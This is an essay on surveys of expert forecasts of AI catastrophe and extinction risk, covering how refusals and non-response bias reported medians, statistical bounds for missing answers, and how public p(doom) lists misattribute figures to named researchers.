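The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), relies less on volunteers drawn to the subject of extinction. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed the same experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, on topics ranging from electricity use to drug discovery. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute chose whom to invite by drawing up lists of highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. It added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others.

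| Group | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The paper reports 339 experts in all, and the others probably joined through recommendations. The acceptance rate may be a little higher than 7%, because the institute randomly sampled some of its sources and might not have written to everybody. It is still low compared with the roughly 15% who took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but taking part in LEAP is much more work. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

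Murphy and colleagues correct for non-response by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. They adjust for age, experience, gender, education, continent, employment at a top AI lab and links to effective altruism, which they found in 14.3% of the people on their original lists. The corrections barely change the results. But the institute can correct only for traits it can look up, and it can't tell from a publication record whether a researcher thinks a probability of catastrophe is meaningful.

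Arvind Narayanan is one of the paper's 23 coauthors. His participation is consistent with his other work, because he and Kapoor want governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, and the paper covers only the first three surveys, which are largely about such milestones. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours in the United States by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

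### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, moved closer to p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI would directly cause the death of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, in two different scenarios:

| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
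|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

These questions avoid part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because respondents no longer have to guess whether someone will build very capable AI. The rapid scenario specifies what AI can do, though it doesn't quite assume superintelligence. A researcher who doesn't expect AI that capable can answer for the slow scenario, and can answer for the rapid one without endorsing it.

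Asking about a catastrophe instead of extinction also helps, since most people would survive and someone could score the forecasts. Plagues and wars offer at least a rough comparison for disasters of that size, but they don't help much in estimating how likely very capable AI is to cause one. Anyone who thinks this has no meaningful probability will find the new question nearly as bad as the old one.

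Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't replace an estimate of extinction, because they only set an upper limit on its probability. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe.

Respondents to the same survey also estimated the probability that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, a question that many more people should find acceptable. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in the XPT, but they gave the higher number here. They seem to doubt the largest disasters, and perhaps rapid progress, more than they doubt that AI could do serious harm.

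The LEAP experts' figures for catastrophe by 2100, 2% and 10%, are both below the 12% from AI experts in the XPT four years earlier, even though AI advanced enormously in between. This may be because LEAP recruited more widely. It also included economists and policy experts, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between types of expert in the first three surveys. The questions were also worded differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

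To turn the two conditional figures into one overall probability, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. LEAP's first survey seemed to provide this, because the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario lies somewhere between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is at least

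$$0.23 \times 10\% + 0.28 \times 2\% + 0.49 \times 2\% \approx 3.8\%$$

and at most about 7.8%. Combining medians and averages from different surveys is rough at best. But the calculation has a worse problem, which is that the 23% was never a probability of rapid progress.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

The first survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress by then. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The original paper and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

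A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, explains why the share of people expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Similarly, a panelist can expect a minority to choose "rapid" while being almost certain that progress won't be rapid.

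Suppose a panelist thinks that the probability of rapid progress is *r*. If it happens, a share *a* of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, a share *b* will say so anyway, because people disagree about what counts. The expected share is

$$s = ra + (1-r)b$$

With *r* = 5%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 15%, the panelist expects about 18% of the panel to choose "rapid", over three times the probability that it will happen. The expected share is certain to equal the probability only if everyone will agree in 2030 about what has happened. Even then, some panelists may report the most likely share instead of the average. In the post's example, someone who thinks a volcano has a 49% chance of erupting by 2050 might answer 0%, because the most likely outcome is that no volcanologist in 2050 will say it has erupted.

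A coauthor replied on the forum and defended the design. The institute can count votes in 2030 and base rewards on the result, whereas "rapid progress" has no such clear test. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. After further criticism from titotal, the institute had corrected both the paper and the announcement by December 2, 2025. In the corrected versions, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

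The post also objects that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, with AI able to handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. A panelist who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose "slow" because no scenario described a stall. The author replied that some panelists believed AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critic and those panelists would have meant opposite things by the same answer, and readers of the averages couldn't have told them apart.

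### Replacing the experts with AI

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses forecasts from AI systems, so it has no human respondents who could drop out. The systems forecast disasters of different sizes, which Harford describes as ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of a catastrophe on the largest scale by 2050 at 8.5% from any cause and below 5% from AI. The figure for AI is broadly in line with the LEAP experts' 1% and 5% for the two scenarios.

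AI forecasters give a number whenever the organizers ask for one, so none drop out. But their forecasts in the Outlook don't measure what researchers believe, and they can't supply the answers of those who refused. The models learned from published writing, which includes figures only from people who were willing to give a p(doom). It is hard to tell whether this affects their forecasts.

The questions about smaller disasters are more promising for people who reject questions about extinction. If AI causes a billion pounds of damage next year, anyone can check who predicted it, and Harford thinks people may learn something about the larger risks from such losses. It is uncertain how much they can learn. Ten percent of humanity is roughly 800,000 times as many people as the smallest disaster on the list, and a trend among small disasters may not continue that far, as the calculation about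 terrorist attacks showed. An AI's escape from human control could also be a different kind of event from the accidents and crimes that precede it.

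## How should refusals be counted when expert groups are compared?

In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both medians include only people who gave a number. Anyone comparing the two groups has to decide whether to leave out the experts who declined or count them in some way.

Statisticians have studied missing answers for decades, mostly in surveys about things like income and employment. Their methods work for some refusals, but were designed for facts that exist even when nobody reports them. A person who thinks extinction has no meaningful probability may have no estimate to report.

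### Why answers go missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when researchers can safely ignore the process that makes data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates Rubin's categories with a weighing scale.

Data are "missing completely at random" if every case has the same chance of going missing, as when a scale's battery dies and some weights go unrecorded. AI Impacts creates gaps like this when it assigns questions to respondents at random, and these gaps only make the sample smaller.

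Data are "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the researcher has recorded. For example, a scale may fail to give a reading more often on a soft surface, but a researcher who recorded the surface can adjust for that. Highly cited researchers were less likely to answer the 2023 ESPAI, and AI Impacts can look up citations. If the highly cited researchers who answered have similar views to those who didn't, giving their answers more weight corrects for their lower response rate.

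Data are "missing not at random" if the chance that a value is missing still depends on the value itself, or on something else nobody recorded. A worn-out scale might fail more often with heavy objects, which would make the average recorded weight too low. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* gives the example of a survey in which poor people are less likely to report their income, which makes the survey's median income too high.

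Whether researchers refuse to give a p(doom) may well depend on what their estimate would be. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, would probably have given a low estimate for the same reason that he rejected Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Published medians are too high if most refusers are like him, and too low if more of them are like Yudkowsky, who dislikes the question and expects everyone to die.

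The completed questionnaires can't show which is true, because they would be the same whatever the refusers would have said. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that "missing at random" is rarely a credible assumption outside an ideal randomized experiment. Researchers often assume it anyway because it lets them report a single number.

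### Refusers with nothing to hide

Neel Nanda's refusal seems similar to a household's refusal to disclose its income, because he apparently has an estimate and keeps it to himself. Narayanan and Kapoor may not have a probability of extinction that they would stand behind, in which case there is no hidden answer for a statistician to infer.

Suppose a survey asks adults how many hours their youngest child sleeps, and people without children leave the question blank. Entering zero for them would make it look as if many children never sleep. Entering the average would be less obviously wrong, but it would still add children who don't exist to the data. It makes more sense to report the average among parents and say how many respondents had no children.

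Someone who refuses on principle could still give a number if required to, as everyone in the XPT was, but might make it up just to fill in the form. The college graduates whose median estimate fell 600,000-fold when the question's format changed probably did something similar.

"The median for all AI experts" can mean either the median of the credences that experts have, which leaves out people without one, or the median if every expert had been forced to answer. The calculations below use the second meaning, which seems closer to what most people who compare the groups have in mind.

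### Dropping refusers or filling in their answers

Published comparisons drop people who decline to give a probability. This gives the right median if those people would have answered much like everyone else, an assumption that is easy to forget because dropping them takes no work.

Some commentators count a refusal as 0%, which is a form of imputation, the statistical term for filling gaps in data with invented values. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data: The Allure of Making Stuff Up*, objects that researchers rarely have good reason to think the invented values resemble the missing ones. He praises the US Census Bureau for admitting that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values" in a housing survey where it copied most missing answers from similar households. The bureau at least drew on similar households, whereas entering 0% for Narayanan and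 Kapoor assigns the lowest possible value to two people who said that no value was justified.

No number entered for a refusal is neutral. If a researcher must give one estimate of an average without assuming anything about the missing answers, Manski recommends the midpoint of the possible range because it minimizes the largest possible error. Suppose 30 experts give an average of 10% and another 15 refuse. The average for all 45 could be anywhere from 6.7%, if every refuser would have said 0%, to 40%, if all would have said 100%. The midpoint is 23.3%, which is the same as entering 50% for each refuser. Hardly anyone would think 50% fairly describes refusers' views, but entering it makes the largest possible error smaller than entering 0% does.

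Weighting can also hide an implausible assumption. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) examined a survey that set out to follow 6,812 randomly chosen young Americans from 1979. By 1991 the organizers knew the employment status of 5,556 of them, and 78% of those had jobs. The survey's standard weights raised the estimate for everybody to 79.6%. For that to be right, about 87% of the missing people must have had jobs, but other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to have been working beforehand.

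### Bounding the median

Horowitz and Manski instead worked out the range of results that the missing answers could produce. If none of the 1,256 people with missing answers had jobs, the employment rate was about 64%, and if all of them did, it was about 82%. Ordinary sampling error could move either limit by only about one percentage point. The missing answers therefore created much more uncertainty than the sample size did, even though 82% of people had answered.

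The same approach works for a median. Let *r* be the share of the group that gives a number. First put every refuser at the bottom, below all the answers. The refusers then fill the lowest 1 − *r* of the group. The median is halfway up, so the share of the whole group between the refusers and the median is

$$0.5 - (1-r) = r - 0.5$$

All the people in that stretch gave numbers. As a share of those who gave numbers, they are (*r* − 0.5)/*r*, so the group's median is at that quantile of the answers. Now put every refuser at the top instead. The half of the group below the median consists entirely of people who answered, and they make up 0.5/*r* of all the answers. Wherever the refusers really belong, the median must therefore satisfy

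$$Q\!\left(\frac{r-0.5}{r}\right) \le \text{median} \le Q\!\left(\frac{0.5}{r}\right)$$

where *Q* gives the quantiles of the answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the general rule for any quantile, of which this is a special case.

| Share who give a number | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47th percentile of the answers | 53rd percentile |
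| 90% | 44th | 56th |
| 80% | 38th | 63rd |
| 67% | 25th | 75th |
| 60% | 17th | 83rd |
| 50% | No limit | The highest answer |
| Under 50% | No limit | No limit |

A few refusals hardly affect the range of possible values for a group's median, but the range widens quickly as more people refuse. Once more than half the group refuses, the median could be anything from 0% to 100%, no matter how many people answered.

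William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey used bounds of this kind in 1954 to check how far non-response could have affected the Kinsey report on sexual behavior. Cochran later decided that the worst-case errors were too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should accept wide bounds when the evidence supports nothing narrower. He proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. A researcher can start with no assumptions, then add one at a time and show how much each one narrows the bounds.

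### The XPT gap with refusers added

Suppose that for every two AI experts who gave the XPT a probability of extinction by 2100, one more had refused. With 29 answers, that would mean about 15 refusers, and *r*, the share who answered, would be two-thirds. The median for the whole group, including refusers, would then lie between the quartiles of the answers given, which were 0.25% and 12%.

Counting all 15 refusers as zeros would lower the experts' median from 3% to 0.25%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. This would reverse the tournament's best-known finding, that experts put the risk higher than superforecasters did, without changing any of the answers given. Counting the refusers at any figures below 0.25% would have the same effect.

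Counting refusals as high estimates has an equally large effect. If all 15 who declined would have said 12% or more, the experts' median rises to 12%, which is about 32 times the superforecasters' median instead of 8 times.

Superforecasters can refuse too. If one had refused for every two who answered, and all the refusers were very worried, counting them would raise the superforecasters' median to 1%, the upper quartile of those who answered.

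| Where the refusers belong | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| No refusers | 3% | 0.38% |
| Expert refusers low | 0.25% | 0.38% |
| Expert refusers high | 12% | 0.38% |
| Expert refusers low, superforecaster refusers high | 0.25% | 1% |
| Refusers in both groups high | 12% | 1% |

If refusers in both groups would have given low probabilities, including them lowers both medians, and the experts' median may well stay higher. A commentator who counts refusers as zeros only among the experts can therefore push the experts' median below the other group's, which might not happen if refusers in both groups were counted as zeros.

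It could take fewer than 15 refusers to bring the experts' median below the superforecasters'. Let *q* be the share of the experts' answers that were already below 0.38%, and let *k* be the number of refusers for each expert who answered. If every refuser is low, the experts' median falls below 0.38% once more than half of the enlarged group is below it:

$$q + k > \frac{1+k}{2} \quad\text{so}\quad k > 1 - 2q$$

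At least a quarter of the experts who answered gave less than 0.38%. If the refusers would all have done the same, it would take at most about one refuser for every two answers to bring the experts' median down to 0.38%. If 30% of the answers were below 0.38%, about 12 refusers would be enough.

At most one of the tournament's 30 or so AI experts declined to give a probability of extinction, which puts the limits on the median at about the 48th and 52nd percentiles. Any other refusers would have to be people who never applied, and nobody knows how many there were, because the invitation spread partly by word of mouth. The calculation shows that a handful of them couldn't reverse the comparison, but that one for every two participants could if nearly all of them thought the risk was tiny. It gives no reason to think that the true median for AI experts is 0.25%.

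The limits narrow if refusers as a group are assumed to be no more worried than people who answer. One argument for this is that those who want AI companies to slow down have a reason to publicize their numbers. Under this assumption, the experts' median would be between 0.25% and 3%. The assumption is plausible but could easily be wrong, and even with it, the answers don't show which of the groups being compared is more worried.

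### Surveys with low response rates

These limits are too wide to be useful for the 2023 ESPAI, because only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached took part. Grace and colleagues found that 47% of those who answered the basic extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone reached would be about 7% (0.15 × 47%) if none of the researchers who didn't take part would have given such an answer, and about 92% if all of them would have.

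Few people will find a range of 7% to 92% informative, so it makes sense to try some less extreme cases. Suppose that researchers who would give at least 10% were *m* times as likely to take part as their colleagues. Their share among all the researchers invited is then

$$\frac{0.47/m}{0.47/m + 0.53}$$

This comes to 37% if *m* is 1.5, 31% if it is 2 and 23% if it is 3. Most of the groups that AI Impacts could compare responded at similar rates, and the largest gaps, such as the one between industry and academia, were a factor of around 1.5. Opinions about AI could affect response rates more than that, but the effect would have to be enormous for researchers who give a probability of at least 10% to be a tiny minority.

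### Offering a way to decline

Survey organizers can also try to reduce the number of unexplained missing answers by adding an option such as "I don't think there is a basis for a number". Many survey researchers would advise against this, based on a study that Jon Krosnick and colleagues published in 2002. They analyzed face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990 and found that a "don't know" option encourages people to skip the effort of forming an opinion. The option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality.

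In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested the advice online. They asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a randomly chosen half of the adults a "don't know" option. They told everyone beforehand that skipping questions was allowed. People without the "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. People with it said "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. On the estate tax, the rate was 38.5%.

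Over 90% of the researchers who saw any given ESPAI question answered it. This is weak evidence that few objected to the questions, or that those who answered believe in their numbers, if ordinary people almost never skip a question about a tax they know nothing about. One of Elkjær and Wlezien's participants, who had said "don't know" and later met the same question without that option, wrote that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

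Overall support for most of the policies changed little, but differences between groups sometimes changed a lot. On the estate tax, people who knew little about politics split almost evenly when they had no "don't know" option. When they had one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. On questions about an infrastructure law and abortion, the option changed whether less informed or better informed people seemed more supportive. The same could happen when researchers compare AI experts with superforecasters, if one group contains more people who have no real estimate. But the experiment was about public opinion on policies, so it can't show how large the effect would be for experts who give probabilities.

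Krosnick's worry still applies. A busy researcher might choose "no basis for a number" because it is quicker than thinking. People also use "don't know" to avoid giving an embarrassing answer, as one study found with questions about racial integration, and an employee of an AI company might have similar reasons to hide a high p(doom). Organizers can deal with some of this by asking people who decline to pick a reason:

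- I have an estimate but prefer not to share it.
- I could give a range but not a single number.
- I don't think the evidence supports any number or range.
- I haven't thought about it enough.
- The question is unclear, or assumes something I reject.

Nanda would presumably choose the first of these, and Narayanan and Kapoor the third. The bounds above make sense for Nanda but not for someone who has no number, so organizers could use the reasons to count how many refusers the bounds should cover. They could also copy Elkjær and Wlezien's design and offer the option to decline to a random half of participants. If the median differs between the halves, the answers of people who would rather decline have been affecting it.

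### When 50% means "no idea"

Some refusals are probably already in the published figures, recorded as numbers. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) looked at surveys in which people estimated the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. Suspiciously many people answered 50%. In two studies, they traced this to questions that left a blank for the answer. Some people seemed to write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", or that they had no idea. The excess disappeared when people chose from a scale marked with the possible answers.

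A person who writes 50% in this sense has refused to estimate, but the survey records somebody who is extremely worried. For illustration, suppose that 5% of the researchers who answered the ESPAI's basic extinction question meant "no idea" by 50%. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.2% to

$$\frac{16.2 - 0.05 \times 50}{0.95} \approx 14.4\%$$

The median would barely move, which is one reason to prefer medians for this question. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, considered how to redistribute the excess answers of 50% across other probabilities. For p(doom), it seems better to prevent these excess answers, because correcting for them would again require imputation, this time by guessing what people with no idea really think.

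Replacing numbers with words wouldn't help. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how 1,202 people interpreted probabilities given in words, in numbers or in both. Those who saw numbers were less prone to the fifty-fifty effect than those who saw only words. A marked scale for p(doom) would need low points such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million so that people could record near-zero estimates. The scale could also influence people's answers, as the reminder about lightning did.

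### Ranges and thresholds

People who reject a single number may accept a range. In *Respondent-Generated Intervals (RGI) For Recall in Sample Surveys*, Press (2004) proposed asking people for a best answer plus the lowest and highest values that could be true. Press meant this for questions about memory, such as how much of something a person had used. With p(doom), the endpoints would be matters of judgment too, but respondents wouldn't have to claim more precision than they have.

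The bounds can also include ranges, because a missing answer is equivalent to the widest possible range, from 0% to 100%. If a panel has five researchers, two might give single estimates of 0.01% and 1%, two might give ranges of 5–50% and 10–90%, and the fifth might refuse. The low ends of their answers are then 0%, 0.01%, 1%, 5% and 10%, with a median of 1%. The high ends are 0.01%, 1%, 50%, 90% and 100%, with a median of 50%. The panel's median is therefore between 1% and 50%.

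If the fifth researcher still won't give a number but agrees that the risk is below 10%, the high ends become 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The panel's median is then between 1% and 10%, rather than between 1% and 50%.

Economists have long used threshold questions for people who won't reveal their income. *Nonparametric Modeling of the Anchoring Effect in an Unfolding Bracket Design* (Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest, 1999) studied a survey of older Americans in which 12.4% of those with earnings didn't say how much they earned. The interviewers then asked those who hadn't said whether the amount was above $25,000, and 73% answered. Most of them also answered a further question, about $50,000 if they had said yes and $5,000 if they had said no. Only about 3% of those with earnings revealed nothing.

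Even with 15 refusers, asking them whether the risk is above 1% could settle which group in the XPT comparison is more worried. At least 15 of the 29 experts who answered put extinction at 3% or more. If 8 of the 15 refusers said the risk was above 1%, then 23 of the 44 experts would be above 1%, so the expert median would be above 1% too, and therefore above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Asking whether the risk is above 1 in 1,000 would identify people with near-zero estimates, but it wouldn't settle this comparison, because 1 in 1,000 is below the superforecasters' median.

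People's answers drift towards whatever threshold the interviewer mentions. An earlier experiment with randomly chosen starting amounts confirmed this for questions about money. Vazquez-Alvarez and colleagues allow for it by assuming only that people are at least as likely to answer correctly as incorrectly. If a share *B* of people say "above", the share who are really below can then be as high as 2(1 − *B*). In the XPT example, 12 of the 15 refusers would have to say "above 1%" instead of 8. Up to 6 of the 15 might really be below, which leaves at least 9 above and brings the total above 1% to at least 24 of the 44. Organizers should also start different people at different thresholds, perhaps 1 in 10 for some and 1 in 100,000 for others, to measure how much the starting point matters.

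Some refusers also won't say whether the risk is above a given threshold. A person whose range is 0.1% to 10% can't honestly say whether the risk is above 1%, and should be able to answer "my range includes 1%". Someone who thinks the evidence supports no range would presumably decline again.

### Comparisons and conditions

Organizers could instead ask whether extinction from AI this century is more or less likely than extinction from another cause. LeCun volunteered such a comparison when he ranked AI below an asteroid. Asteroids are a good choice because the risk from them is unusually well understood. A refuser who says AI is the greater danger has ruled out the very lowest estimates, and one who says it is the smaller danger has in effect given a near-zero estimate. Nuclear war is a less useful comparison because its probability is also disputed, but more people may have an opinion about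 it.

Conditional questions suit people who object to part of the question. Dietterich disliked having to assume that someone will build machines that outperform people at everything. Yudkowsky thinks a probability of doom is useful only if it depends on what people do. Organizers could ask for one estimate assuming governments agree to a treaty and another assuming companies keep racing, and let respondents mark a scenario as impossible. The answers are harder to combine into one figure, and conditional questions don't help someone who objects to the last step, from very capable AI to extinction, where the evidence is thinnest.

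### A reporting standard

Organizers can usually report sampling error by following established rules, but they have no agreed way to report the error that comes from missing answers. Manski, in *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse*, suggests that statistical agencies publish ranges that assume nothing about those answers, and then narrower ones based on stated assumptions. Surveys and tournaments about extinction could do the same:

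1. Report how many people the organizers invited, how many took part, how many saw the extinction question and how many gave a number. If nobody knows how many received an invitation, say so.
2. Count explicit refusals separately from skipped questions, and break them down by reason.
3. Count answers of exactly zero separately from refusals, and never convert one into the other.
4. Describe the median as the median of those who gave a number, and give the quartiles with it.
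5. If more than half of the group gave a number, give the highest and lowest medians that the missing answers allow. Otherwise, give limits on the share of people above a few thresholds, such as 1% and 10%.
6. State any assumption that narrows these limits, and treat refusers the same way in every group.

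## How should commentators report experts who give no number?

Sam Altman has had two very different entries in the same online table of p(doom) figures, and he supplied neither number. PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a copy of the table from about June 2025, lists him at above 50%, based on a 2016 CNN article that quoted him as saying AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Longer versions of the quotation also mention the great companies people would create in the meantime, so he was probably joking. A later version of the table lists him at above 0%, because he called the risk "big enough to take seriously" in 2025. A reader who compared the two versions might think Altman had become much less worried.

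Other entries changed too, including Yoshua Bengio's, which went from 50% to 20%. The 50% was the chance he gave of human-level AI within a decade, which was only one input to his estimate.

The figure reported for Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, changed from 50% to 10–90%. The range comes from a 2022 essay in which he imagined that companies would develop transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. So 10–90% is the range of opinions he found reasonable, and his own estimate could be anywhere inside it.

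Richard Sutton, a critic of Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, was listed at 0% based on a recorded lecture. The later version leaves him out.

### Who gets onto a list?

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, publishes one of the most widely reused lists, the *List of p(doom) values*. It has 22 named people, four surveyed groups and five comparisons, including Russian roulette and a shark attack. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no deadline, but it doesn't explain how it chose the 22. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't among them, and LeCun is the only person ranked below the superforecasters, which makes him look more isolated than he is.

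*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 12 people, all with numbers, drawn from PauseAI's list and two other sources. The 12 don't illustrate the spread of opinion among AI researchers well, although the list's position just after the 2023 ESPAI result for extinction within 100 years suggests that they do. Ten of them (83%) are at 10% or higher, compared with 41% of the researchers who answered that survey question. The other two, LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, are at below 0.01% and 0%. Nobody on the list is near the survey's median of 5%.

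A list of experts' estimates probably favors people with extreme views, because journalists find them more interesting to interview and quote. Someone who says "maybe 3%" is less likely to make the news, and someone who declines to answer has no figure to list.

AI Impacts keeps a more careful list, which gives the event, year and source for each estimate. Toby Ord, for example, appears twice, with 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and 20% for humanity failing to survive in charge of its future if someone creates a more intelligent system this century. In a table with one row per person, the compiler would have to drop one of these estimates and would probably leave out the condition on the 20%.

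*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes scientists and adds a p(doom) for only some of them. It can therefore include people without a number, such as Bengio, who is quoted on how little time there may be. But people promoting the book have little reason to quote anyone who isn't worried. The page also quotes Hinton's personal estimate of over 50%, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the 10–20% he gave after allowing for other people's views.

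Commentators who compile lists of estimates could avoid most of these problems by choosing the people before looking up their answers. They might take the 50 most cited machine learning researchers and record a number, a refusal or "no public statement" for each. Many rows would have no number, which would show readers how few of these researchers have a public p(doom).

### How LeCun became a zero

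LeCun clearly thinks the risk is very low, but the figure of less than 0.01% may not be his. The later version of the online table cites an April 2024 TechRadar article, *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. The article describes him as one of the "three godfathers of AI" who works at Meta and gives his estimate as "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", but doesn't quote him. PauseAI's list describes him in almost the same words, and the article ends by referring readers to an unnamed list of p(doom) figures. TechRadar may well have copied the entry from PauseAI. If so, the table's figure also comes from PauseAI and doesn't independently confirm PauseAI's list.

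LeCun may have made only the asteroid comparison, and someone else may have converted it into a percentage. At the impact rates given earlier, the chance of an impact per century is about 0.02% for an asteroid at least 1 kilometer wide and 0.002% for one at least 5 kilometers wide. Whoever did the conversion could have used either figure, or a much lower one for an asteroid large enough to kill everyone.

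Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* goes further, recording his p(doom) as "~0%" with "high" confidence and citing a press interview. It isn't clear whether the confidence is LeCun's or the wiki editors'. A commenter on the LessWrong post *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* asked whether LeCun was on record as saying "zero threat", or even as putting the risk below 0.1%. The commenter had found him calling a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable, "utterly impossible", but that rules out only one route to catastrophe.

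Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that LeCun used a different comparison in September 2026. He said that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This allows for much higher numbers than the asteroid comparison does. For someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 5%, "a lot less likely" might mean 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% on the lists. LeCun still belongs with the people who give near-zero estimates, but his latest words don't support such an exact figure.

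The numbers also appear in an economics paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, in which Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. They write that experts' guesses range from "a confident 0%" for LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky, citing PauseAI's list. But their own table, taken from the same list, gives LeCun's guess as below 0.01%.

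The difference between 0% and 0.01% matters a great deal in a paper about how much to spend on safety. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction means 800,000 deaths in expectation, while a 0% chance means none, so no spending would be worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner's conclusions don't depend on LeCun's figure, because they calculate the tolerable risk rather than estimate the actual risk. But anyone who cites their paper for LeCun's views will repeat the error.

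They also say that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned estimates of "about 10-25%" in interviews. But Altman has said that he never knew how to put an exact number on it, so grouping him with the other two attributes to him an estimate he hasn't given.

Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and that well-meaning AI later goes wrong and can't be corrected (*p*₄):

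$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

For LeCun's row, the paper sets the first of its four inputs at 50% and the others at 1% each, which gives about 0.01%. The paper warns readers not to attribute these inputs to the people named in the table. Another row, "Radically Agnostic", sets all four at 50% and gives 19%, which the paper matches to Bengio's 20%. The label could mislead readers into thinking that 19% is what someone with no idea should believe. The same ignorance would give about 9% if the arrival of transformative AI were split into two steps of 50% each, and 50% if there were only one step from today to doom.

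| Where the entry appears | LeCun's position |
|---|---|
| TechRadar, April 2024 | "<0.01%" |
| Longterm Wiki | "~0%", "high" confidence |
| Growiec and Prettner, text | "a confident 0%" |
| Growiec and Prettner, table | "< 0.01%" |
| LeCun in Axios, September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

### "Zero concerns"

In the headline of Forlini's interview, published on October 1, 2026, Fortune wrote that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, Forlini uses those two words about the summer's security incidents, and in the same sentence she quotes him as not being worried "at all" about extinction.

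The change barely alters LeCun's meaning, since someone who isn't worried at all can fairly be said to have no concerns. But it puts "zero" next to "human extinction" inside quotation marks, so the compiler of a p(doom) list could easily mistake it for an estimate. The two statements also need different evidence. A person can be unworried about the Hugging Face incident because better security would have prevented it, but that is little reason to be unworried about machines far more capable than today's.

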